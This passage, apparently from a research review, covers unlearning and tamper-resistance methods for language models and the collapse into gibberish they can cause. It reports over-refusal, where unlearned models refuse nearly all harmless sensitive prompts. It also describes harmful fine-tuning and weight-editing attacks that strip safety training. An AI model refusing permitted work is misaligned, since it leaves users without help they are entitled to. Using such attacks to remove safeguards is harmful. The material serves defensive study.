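| DPO | 17.5% | 17.3% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 13.3% | 35.3% | 68.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 76.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 74.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.0% | 67.7% | 85.3% | 74.6% |

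The model in the last row refuses nearly all sensitive-sounding prompts, yet its MMLU score rose slightly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that requires only a letter as the answer, so its score cannot show that the model has stopped answering questions in conversation.

Circuit breakers did much worse here than in Zou and colleagues' own test, where refusals on Llama-3 reached only 6.2%. The two results are compatible. Zou and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations, which rarely come near the harmful region, and Lu and colleagues chose prompts that do. Their own remedy, X-Boundary, adds a third loss,

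*L*_separate = max(0, cos(*h*(refusal), *h*₀(borderline harmless answer)))

which pushes the activations for refusals away from those for borderline but harmless questions. It matched circuit breakers on attacks with far fewer false refusals, though PHTest refusals on Llama-3 were still twice the original rate.

### Comparison with filtered pretraining data

The 2024 papers all tried to suppress knowledge that a model already had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared this with never teaching the model that knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and their stricter filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a biology blocklist. They also applied circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, to a model trained on unfiltered data.

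Circuit breakers and filtering both had only minor effects on general ability. Circuit breakers did slightly better when the hazardous questions came with a list of answers, and filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each answer separately. Adding latent adversarial training made little overall difference, though it helped against some attacks on the prompt. The researchers left out TAR, a method for making models resist tampering, partly because earlier studies had found that it damaged fluency and unrelated abilities.

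The methods differed most when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data could read the passage and answer correctly, but models with circuit breakers usually could not. This fits the account of scrambled activations, in which a circuit-broken model has trouble processing any text on the subject, rather than just lacking certain facts as a filtered model does. O'Brien and colleagues count this as an advantage, because someone misusing a filtered model could supply the missing facts through a search tool, and they recommend combining the two defences. However, a biologist who pastes in an abstract and asks about it also gets no useful answer from a circuit-broken model. The advantage is also fragile, because further training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers.

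The study scored multiple-choice and fixed answers from models without chat training, so it gives little information about how often the circuit-broken models would have written gibberish to a user.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

If RMU needs only some strong signal to drown out the hazardous knowledge, the signal might as well mean something. Dang and colleagues tested this idea in 2026. They trained a simple classifier to tell apart two sets of activations, for example for true and false answers, and used the classifier's weights as a concept vector λ of length one. The target for hazardous text then becomes

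*h*₀(*x*) + *c*λ

with the same kind of retain term as before. A vector for truthfulness lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as a random vector did, and raised its scores on a test of truthful answers.

Unlearning with the refusal vector raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%, while MMLU fell by only 1.3 points. With a random vector, the rate was 4.8%. The retain set was again encyclopedia text, which contains no user instructions, so probably nothing in training kept the activations on instructions from changing. The random vector may also have changed these activations without producing anything that looked like a refusal.

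Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, also aims to make the model refuse, and gets better results. They start from a model already unlearned with RMU, collect 20 prompts that it rejects, and extract a refusal vector r from its activations on these prompts. They then train the model further to move its activations on hazardous text towards *c*r. Afterwards, they ask the model hazardous biology questions and, whenever it declines, ask again.

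| | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa's refusals were more stable than those from ordinary fine-tuning. On a commonsense test, the model agreed with its own earlier answers 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the original model. However, it did not refuse nearly 40% of the hazardous questions. Comparing ReVa with the model that refused everything suggests that the source of the refusal vector matters, but the two studies also used different layers, data and tests. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of steering may only mask the hazardous knowledge.

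### Is incoherence an acceptable safe response?

Incoherent output can be a useful defence because gibberish is useless to a misuser. Li and colleagues took one biology and one computer-security question and used an automated attack to search for prompts that would extract the answers from Yi-34B. The attack succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps. Against the model unlearned with RMU, it ran for 2,500 steps, over seven hours, and still produced gibberish. Two questions are thin evidence, and brief fine-tuning can restore much of what RMU suppresses, although users who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model.

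*OBLIVIATE* (2025) counts blank answers as complete unlearning. On questions about TOFU's invented authors, it ranks a model that returns only blanks above one retrained without data about those authors, because the retrained model still writes related text. This reverses the usual standard, which treats the retrained model as the ideal. Not knowing about the authors would not by itself make a model return blanks.

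Gu and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should admit what it does not know. They asked models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. The model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and the one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. Gu and colleagues' definition classes both answers as dishonest. A patient could act on the invented description, and might mistake the repeated tokens for a technical fault and try again.

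Incoherence, like a stock refusal, can reveal what developers removed. Anyone who noticed that Peleg and colleagues' model became incoherent only at the capitalised "Challenger" could infer what the forget set contained. Developers can hide the removal only if the model gives a plausible wrong answer, which misleads the user.

Damaged models can also be hard to evaluate. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E to multiple-choice questions, models damaged by gradient ascent chose it often, but they chose option E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", so the choice was not evidence that they recognised their limits. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate at which NPO models chose it dropped to 19%, roughly chance. Under the instructions Peleg and colleagues gave their automated judge, loops and word salad count as gibberish but any coherent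 refusal passes, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A model can score low on hazardous questions without becoming incoherent. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) included fluency on the erased topic in the training objective and still brought WMDP accuracy close to chance. The method also produced more fluent text than RMU, as measured by perplexity.

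Much of the disagreement is about who will see the gibberish. If it appears only after an attacker has defeated the model's refusals, ordinary users lose little, but the over-refusal results and the Challenger case show how often harmless prompts are treated as harmful. Zou and colleagues tested a small classifier as an alternative. It reads the activations as the model writes, without scrambling them, and if it detects harm, it stops the answer and substitutes a refusal message. At a similar rate of false refusals, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 6.8% of the time against the classifier and 3.1% against circuit breakers. The attackers did not know that the classifier was there. Zou and colleagues suggest using both, so that a classifier detects when a circuit breaker has triggered and replaces the gibberish with an explanation. This would work for a model that a company hosts itself, but anyone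 who downloads the model can remove the classifier.

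## Methods that cause collapse on purpose

Some methods use collapse to protect models that other people can fine-tune. They prepare the model so that training it on harmful data ruins it. Another method, Partial Model Collapse, makes a model unlearn private facts by causing it to collapse only on questions about them. Both approaches need collapse to occur only under a chosen condition, so their experiments also show how well developers can confine it.

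### SEAM: opposing the two gradients

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them further, and a few harmful questions and answers are often enough to undo the safety training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safety training of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper's method, SEAM, is meant to make such an attack leave the attacker with a useless model.

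SEAM compares two gradients. The first, *g*_a, is the gradient of the prediction loss on harmful answers, which an attacker's training follows downhill. The second, *g*_b, is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. One harmful training step with learning rate η changes the ordinary loss by about

−η(*g*_a · *g*_b)

Harmful training also improves ordinary answers when the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses point in similar directions, and damages them when the gradients point in opposite directions. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, each harmful training step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine negative. Yan and colleagues' correction for unlearning instead protects retained knowledge by removing the part of each forgetting step that would affect it.

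The full loss has three terms:

*L* = *L*_unlearn + α*L*_refuse + β cos(*g*_a, *g*_b)

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. Plain gradient ascent could ruin the model before release, so Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of this loss. This divides the gradient by the loss, which weakens the updates as the loss grows. The second term is the ordinary loss on refusals written by GPT-4o. The weights are α = 1 and β = 0.01.

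Minimising the cosine requires knowing how each gradient changes as the parameters move. An exact calculation would need a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. SEAM instead computes each gradient twice, at the current parameters θ and after a tiny shift εδ, and uses

(*g*(θ + εδ) − *g*(θ)) / ε

Each of the 500 training steps uses a batch of harmful answers, refusals and ordinary instructions to compute the gradients of the three terms and update the parameters. When the researchers left out the cosine term, later harmful training hardly affected the model's general ability, so the opposed gradients cause the collapse. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to chance even before any attack.

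### Harmful training on SEAM models

Wang and colleagues then trained protected and unprotected models on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 100. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where random guessing scores about 25. The table shows results at the second-highest learning rate.

| Model | Harmfulness before, with SEAM | Harmfulness after, with SEAM | Harmfulness after, unprotected | Ability before, with SEAM | Ability after, with SEAM |
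|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.0 | 0.2 | 78.8 | 50.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 | 52.5 | 77.3 | 59.3 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 0.1 | 77.8 | 63.3 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 77.4 | 51.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 16.0 | 79.4 | 55.2 | 26.6 |

At this rate, the protected Llama-2 answered a harmful question with strings such as "you can the to a you you you". At the highest rate, all five models scored zero for harmfulness and between 22 and 27 for ability. At the lowest rate, Llama-2 kept most of its ability, scoring 47.9, and scored only 2.6 for harmfulness, compared with 47.3 without protection. A model protected by SEAM therefore keeps refusing under weak attacks and collapses under strong ones.

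Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30. By that rule, the attack on Llama-3.2-3B in the table succeeded, as did one on Llama-3.1-8B at a lower learning rate (harmfulness 12.6, ability 35.5), though both models remained far less harmful than unprotected ones. Qwen2.5-3B's harmfulness score of 52.5 is harder to interpret. The model's ability was at the level of guessing, and the classifier tends to react to words such as "yes" and "sure", so it may have scored gibberish as harmful. Even before any attack, protection lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ability from 61.5 to 55.2, though Llama-2 lost less than one point.

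### CTRAP and SDD

SEAM leaves open what the ruined model will write. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, choose the output in advance. During safety training, their method calculates where one step of harmful training would take the parameters:

θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on harmful answers)

It then minimises the usual safety loss at θ plus a weighted collapse loss at θ′. The collapse loss is the average of −log *p*("error") over all positions in ordinary dialogue. The released model should write normally, but moving its weights in the harmful direction should make "error" the most likely next word at every position.

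Yi and colleagues trained three models on 100 to 500 harmful examples. Compared with ordinary safety training, CTRAP reduced the average share of harmful answers from 39.4% to 5.2% on Gemma2-9B, from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B. The result depended on the size of the simulated step, α. In one test, 2.2% of answers were harmful with α = 0.1, compared with 12.2% with α = 0.01 and 10.5% with α = 1.

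The evidence that the models collapsed is weaker. One sample answer begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" to the end. Yi and colleagues say the collapse loss rises during harmful training, but by their formula it should fall as "error" becomes more likely.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses only ordinary supervised training. It pairs about 8,000 harmful prompts with fluent answers on unrelated subjects, so a question about cyberbullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. Later fine-tuning the model on harmful data makes these fluent answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues expect that to lower the quality of the model's answers in general.

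| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original model | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| MMLU, with SDD | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| MMLU, with SDD, after harmless fine-tuning | 45.9 | 49.1 |
| MMLU, with SDD, after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Answers rated most harmful, with SDD, before harmful fine-tuning | 15.1% | 0% |
| The same after 100 harmful examples | 18.1% | 0% |
| The same, unprotected | 43.3% | 80.0% |

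The argument has a gap, because harmful training makes the biography less likely after a question about cyberbullying but not necessarily after a question about the author. The damage spreads only if the two contexts share parameters, and the accompanying theorem shows only that a loss of ability can occur under some conditions. The MMLU comparison also lacks an unprotected model that went through the same harmful training. SDD still probably caused most of the fall, because harmful training lowered the unprotected Llama-2's general ability by only a point or two in the SEAM experiments.

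### Does the trap hold under other training?

SEAM's formula describes one small step from the released weights, and CTRAP simulates only one step. An attacker takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and nothing keeps the gradients opposed during them.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested CTRAP, SDD and four defences without a trap over longer training. They applied each defence to four models, then trained each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

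The traps also did not reliably ruin the model. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The greatest loss of ability that Zloczower and colleagues describe came from VAA, which has no trap. VAA trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when its weights are slightly disturbed. Harmful training lowered the ability of Qwen3-8B with VAA from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. Safety training can therefore leave a model prone to collapse in later training even when its designers did not intend it. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact figures may vary.

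SEAM was not among the six. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, which used 10 to 200 times as many steps at much lower learning rates, harmfulness stayed below 10 and ability fell to between 25.0 and 45.5. SEAM also worked when the harmful training data covered different subjects from those used to build it, except at the lowest learning rate, where harmfulness reached 11.7 and ability stayed at 49.7.

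SEAM offers almost no protection against an attacker who does not fine-tune. A known attack that directly edits the weights succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM and 99% without it. Additional training on more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36%. Collapsed models are hard to repair. Training them for 50 passes through 10,000 examples raised ability from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights still has the original copy and can start again with different settings, so a collapse wastes one training run.

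### Can innocent fine-tuning set it off?

The traps did little harm to ordinary users on standard tasks. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on each task, first without the trap and then with it.

| | Film-review sentiment | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B-chat | 94.0 / 94.4 | 90.0 / 89.7 | 18.8 / 17.3 |
| CTRAP, average of three models | 93.0 / 93.7 | 85.6 / 84.9 | 40.7 / 40.7 |

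These tasks look nothing like harmful data. Training on toxicology notes or security reports would be a harder case, because the gradients might resemble those from harmful data. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. General ability rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and wrong refusals on a separate test fell from 16% to 8%. However, they trained LoRA adapters rather than the full network, and in other tests even training on harmful data with LoRA lowered SEAM's general ability only to about 48. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of full fine-tuning on harmless data that sounds dangerous.

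Mixing some harmful text into an otherwise harmless dataset did not set off the trap either. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the SEAM model still scored 50.8 on ability and 9.5 on harmfulness, while the unprotected model scored 76.6 on harmfulness. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of ability as the harmful share grows, but their scores barely change. The model seems to have stayed safe because it kept refusing. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, which also supplied the ordinary instructions for building the trap, so other data might give a less favourable result.

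### Unlearning through self-training

Partial Model Collapse deliberately uses model collapse. When a model trains on its own output, each round learns from a finite sample, and whatever the sample misses is lost. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time and the next round trains on 20 sampled answers. The sample lacks that answer with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly will never give it again. Rare answers tend to disappear first. According to *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), more synthetic data cannot restore the lost variety.

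Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, prove that developers can steer this loss by also including fixed examples of chosen answers in every round. The probability of all other answers then goes to zero. With 10 fixed examples and 90 sampled ones, that probability falls by an average of 10% per round, leaving 12% of its original value after 20 rounds.

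For a language model, nobody has a list of suitable replacement answers, so the method uses a score instead. The model writes several answers to each sensitive question. The method picks the one that shares the least wording with the model's original answer, and the model trains on it:

*L* = λ × (loss on retained questions and answers) + (loss on the selected answers)

If 5% of a model's answers have the highest possible score, the best of ten answers will have that score 40% of the time. If training then raised the model's own rate to 40%, the best of ten would have the highest score 99% of the time in the next round. Scholten and colleagues prove that the score converges to its maximum if the model produces some top-scoring answers at the start and training introduces no errors. Real networks do not meet the second condition.

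Both terms are ordinary prediction losses that cannot fall below zero, so this method does not increase a loss without limit, as gradient ascent can. The true answer is never a training target, but the model's early samples may repeat it, and the method still uses that answer to score them.

### How well the loss stayed confined

The proof assumes that each question belongs either to the forget set or to the retained data. In a real network the two share parameters, and only the retain loss limits changes to the rest of the model's behavior. Scholten and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it by training them to forget 10% of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. Llama soon gave empty answers, but only to the forget questions and their paraphrases. In all three models, performance on retained material dropped when the answers to forget questions collapsed,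 then quickly recovered.

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.4 | 59.2 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 71.5 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 |

The "before" scores come from models that had not yet been fine-tuned to learn about the TOFU authors, and this fine-tuning may explain part of the losses. Llama's MMLU score fell by about one point even though the model had stopped answering a whole class of questions.

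The researchers also looked for damage to the model's ordinary use of words. A model that should forget that a certain man is a carpenter still needs the word "carpenter" elsewhere. In encyclopedia text, NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set by 0.12 on average, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. Under Partial Model Collapse, the changes were small and averaged zero. On the forget questions, the models often answered with invented facts, gibberish or a stock refusal. The score rewards any departure from the original answer, including an empty one, so it doesn't encourage coherent answers.

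Scholten and colleagues used two tests to measure leakage. In the first, they drew 100 answers to each question about the material to be forgotten and kept the one closest to the truth. Partial Model Collapse leaked much less than NPO. Training on "I don't know" also looked safe, but when they supplied the opening words of an answer, that model produced much of what it should have forgotten. The second test used 84 multiple-choice questions. NPO often made the correct option so unlikely that one could find it by picking the least likely option, which was not the case with Partial Model Collapse. The first test measures shared wording, so an empty answer gets a perfect score. They left attempts to retrain the removed knowledge to future work.

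The collapse was also sensitive to the training settings. Phi-1.5 needed at least ten samples per question to reach the highest score, and sampling at temperatures above 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common, reduced its performance on retained material. Gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that should not affect the result, changed the course of unlearning even with the other settings and random seed unchanged.

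## Detecting collapse in a model's outputs

Developers can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, by having it answer prompts and checking the answers. Collapsed text takes several forms, and each test catches only some. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with TOFU's invented authors, a model trained with NPO kept writing "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." A model trained with SCRUB, which pushes the model's probabilities on the forget set away from their original values, produced stray letters and punctuation.

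### Counting repeated phrases

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The simplest test measures how many of them differ:

distinct-*n* = number of different *n*-grams / total number of *n*-grams

The share of repeated *n*-grams is one minus this value. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead reports the share of the single most frequent 4-gram. The table shows these measures for the NPO model's seven-word loop.

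| | Written once | Three times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total 4-grams | 4 | 18 | 67 |
| Different 4-grams | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Distinct-4 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Share of the most frequent 4-gram | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Distinct-4 detects the loop. The share of the most frequent 4-gram falls as the loop continues, because the loop cycles through seven different 4-grams. This share would be 1 for "always always always always", so it detects one-word loops but can miss a loop over a whole sentence.

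Neither measure detects word salad, since random words rarely form the same 4-gram twice. Peleg and colleagues used a related score, the entropy of two-word and three-word phrases, which was 752 for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At high learning rates, a model trained with NPO scored 551 and one trained with RMU scored 566, so they looked about equally repetitive. But when a language model compared their answers with the original model's, the NPO model had a win rate of 31.5% and the RMU model only 3.6%, counting each tie as half a win.

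Long texts naturally reuse common phrases, and *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) warns that length distorts diversity measures. Developers should therefore cut all answers to the same length before comparing the checkpoint's answers with those of the model from before safety training.

A distinct-4 test misses stock refusals if it scores each answer separately. "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information" has a distinct-4 of 1 because none of its five 4-grams repeats. If a model gives this answer to 100 questions, only 5 of the 500 4-grams are distinct, so distinct-4 over all the answers is 0.01.

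### Compression ratio

The compression program gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so text that loops shrinks far more than ordinary prose. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original size and reports average ratios of 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text. By comparison, gzip reduces 100 repetitions of "always" and a space from 700 bytes to about 33, a ratio of 0.05. Random characters contain few repeats and compress worse than ordinary prose, so an unusually high or low ratio is suspicious. Some papers, including *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, invert the ratio, so a high value means repetition.

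The compression test works poorly on short answers. A gzip file carries 18 bytes of overhead, so the six letters of "Athens" grow to about 26 bytes. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) avoids this by joining all of a model's outputs before compressing them, which also exposes a model that gives the same refusal to every question. But one broken answer among hundreds hardly changes the result.

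Repetition can be legitimate. One sample in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* explains a food chain in a child's voice, using the same sentence pattern throughout. Poems, tables and code can also trigger false alarms.

### Perplexity under another model

For this test, a separate language model computes the perplexity of the checkpoint's text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *q*(word | earlier words))

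where *N* is the number of words and *q* is the scoring model's probability. High perplexity means that the scoring model found the text surprising, as it would with word salad.

A loop lowers perplexity, because the scoring model soon assigns a high probability to the repeated words. If it gives each word of the seven-word loop a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.95 on every repeat, the perplexity is 20 when the words appear once, 2.8 when they appear three times and 1.4 when they appear ten times. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, GPT-2 gave human text an average perplexity of 40.0 and machine text 30.2. A test that treats lower perplexity as better would therefore rank the loop above ordinary writing.

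Developers need both a lower and an upper limit on perplexity, based on the original model's answers to the same prompts. Fluent nonsense can still fall within these limits, such as an answer about quantum mechanics to a question about a launch pad. The upper limit can also reject good text in a language or format that the scoring model predicts poorly.

Papers also use "perplexity" for a different test, in which the checkpoint itself scores a fixed text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) divides the checkpoint's perplexity by the original model's perplexity on the same text. A ratio near one on retained text suggests that the model still predicts such text normally, and an increase on the forget set is compatible with successful unlearning. But the checkpoint predicts each token from well-written text rather than from its own output, so this test can miss a model that loops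 only when it generates text.

### Gibberish classifiers and language-model judges

A gibberish classifier is a small model trained to recognise nonsense. The one in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text. Its accuracy is 97.36% on a text classification task, but that figure does not measure how well it recognises the output of collapsed models. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a classifier score, because unlearning can damage fluency, especially on the forget set. A classifier given only the answer cannot detect whether a fluent sentence is relevant to the question.

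A language-model judge can read the question too, but its verdict depends on its instructions. Peleg and colleagues tell theirs to ignore correctness and mark an answer as gibberish if any part of it is incoherent. An answer that starts well but ends in nonsense therefore counts as gibberish, even if it contains the right fact. Because the judge should pass fluent answers that are wrong, it may also pass some that are irrelevant to the question.

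They checked this judge against 14 people, using answers that several unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave to questions about the forgotten topics. The judge disagreed with the human verdict in only 4 of 278 cases. Ten of the questions went to all 14 participants, who all agreed on nine of them. This is the best direct evidence for any of the tests described here, although it covers answers of at most 50 tokens from versions of one small model.

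Judging which of two answers is better proved much less reliable. At least three people rated each pair, and they all agreed on only about half of the pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the automated judge gave inconsistent verdicts in 55.3% of cases, excluding those it judged a tie in both orders. They therefore counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

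Other studies define gibberish differently. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tests models that listen and speak at the same time. Its judge labels a minute of speech as gibberish if the English is largely uninterpretable, but repetition alone doesn't count. Peleg and colleagues' judge would therefore label the loop about discipline as gibberish, while this one might not. Gibberish rates from different studies are comparable only if the definitions match.

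### Gibberish rates after unlearning

Lu and colleagues report how often Llama-2-7B answered the 400 TOFU forget questions with gibberish after different kinds of unlearning. They also report ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the reference's words that belong to the longest sequence appearing in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps.

| | Gibberish on forget questions | ROUGE on forget set | ROUGE on retain set |
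|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Retrained model | 0% | 0.381 | 0.917 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | 0.268 | 0.302 |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.286 | 0.318 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 4.08% | 0.407 | 0.797 |
| GDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 0% | 0.419 | 0.601 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0% | 0.028 | 0.804 |

A model that produces no gibberish can still have other faults. GDiff produced none and came close to the retrained model on the forget set, but its retain-set score fell from 0.901 to 0.601. The model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.028 on the forget set, far below the retrained model's 0.381, because it refused instead of guessing. Further training on the retained data alone also produced no gibberish, but the forget-set score was still 0.772, so the model had forgotten little.

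The gibberish rates cover only the forget questions, so they do not show what NPO's answers looked like on the retain set, where its score fell by almost two thirds. The variation between runs is also unclear. The published spread is 0.00 for every method, but NPO's rate of 23.58% does not correspond to a whole number of the 400 questions, so it must be an average of runs that differed.

These rates do not hold in other experiments. Peleg and colleagues also tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, to remove four real topics one after another. Their judge found gibberish in 84.1% of answers on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 94.1% on Ministral-3-3B, compared with 0% in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Peleg and colleagues trained for 20 passes per topic and Lu and colleagues for one, but the models, data and learning rates also differed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

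### When collapse looks like success

Gradient ascent's score of 0.000 for overlap with the unwanted text is further from the retrained model's score, which is the target, than GDiff's 0.419. Ranking the methods in the table only by low overlap would wrongly put gradient ascent first.

Overlap scores can also miss knowledge that the model retains. Li and colleagues describe "spurious unlearning", in which the model rephrases the sensitive information, which lowers the overlap score even though the information is still there. They therefore recommend language-model judges. But a judge that checks only for the forbidden fact can still count collapse as successful forgetting. Peleg and colleagues instruct their forgetting judge to count gibberish as forgotten, so they need their separate gibberish judge to detect collapse.

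*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* measured refusals, coherence and repetition on all 400 forget questions. None of the tested settings produced a refusal, and failed answers were degenerate text. The forgetting part of the overall score did not distinguish usable answers from broken ones, so choosing the setting with the best score would have missed the one with the most coherent answers.

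General-knowledge tests can miss collapse too. Peleg and colleagues tried several learning rates for PDU, an unlearning method that treats retained performance as a constraint. At the highest rate, Qwen3.5-9B's MMLU score fell only from 79.8% to 78.8%, but its phrase-entropy score fell from 808 to 262, and it won only 4% of comparisons with the original model, counting ties as half a win.

### When collapse looks like danger

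Safety classifiers typically label Dong and colleagues' example, "Car. Car. Car.", as safe, but a test that looks for refusal phrases would count it as compliance.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily further training removes the refusals of 21 openly available models. For most attacks, they tried 40 combinations of training settings per model and selected the version with the highest harmfulness score. To avoid selecting broken models that appear harmful, they considered only versions whose score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, had fallen by no more than 10% from the original model's.

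Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, not far above guessing. Hossain and colleagues argue that such a model is unlikely to give an attacker much practical help. Their harmfulness score already depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, yet they found the limit necessary.

The limit is more useful for detecting damage than for ruling it out. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four tests, covering conversation, instruction-following, mathematics and coding, fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But the Qwen3.5-9B result shows that a model with a stable multiple-choice score may still be unable to write.

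Reading the answers helps to explain a low score. One model trained with the tamper-resistance method TAR failed to give the required letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro answers. When a language model graded the answers by meaning, the TAR model's score rose from 18% to 24%, so bad formatting explained only part of the loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with another defence called CTRL, scored 8% and sometimes repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of data did similar damage, which suggests that the data or training settings caused it rather than the defence's technique.

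Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers to harmful requests from each of several models. Before any tampering, five of Qwen3-4B's answers and four of the basic Mistral-7B's were incoherent. Ten answers per model are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but these results show why a collapse test needs the original model as a baseline.

Studies of emergent misalignment use a coherence cut-off instead. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In the 2025 experiments that named the effect, Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence. This keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned, but it can hide collapse. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are gibberish and 4 of the other 10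 are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 40% among the coherent answers and 4% among all of them, and neither figure shows that most answers are gibberish. A study that uses a cut-off should therefore also report the share of answers it excludes.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* includes failed output in its average coherence score. It rates each minute from 1 to 5 and gives silence a 1, so a model cannot improve its score by falling silent. Evaluations of text models could likewise give empty answers the lowest score.

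### A test set for release

No single test covers every form of collapse, so checking a model before release needs several tests and varied prompts. Researchers have tested some parts of the combination proposed below, but not the whole as a way of deciding which models to release.

**Targeted prompts** ask about whatever the safety training was meant to change. For each fact to be forgotten, Peleg and colleagues ask for the fact, give the fact and ask for the topic, and ask indirectly without naming the topic. They write 15 variants of each question. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) takes the worst result across the paraphrases of each forget question. It uses the average for retained questions, because a new wording may prompt an equally valid answer that differs from the reference. For collapse, developers should report both the average gibberish rate and the rate in the worst group of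 prompts, because an average can hide a small group that always fails.

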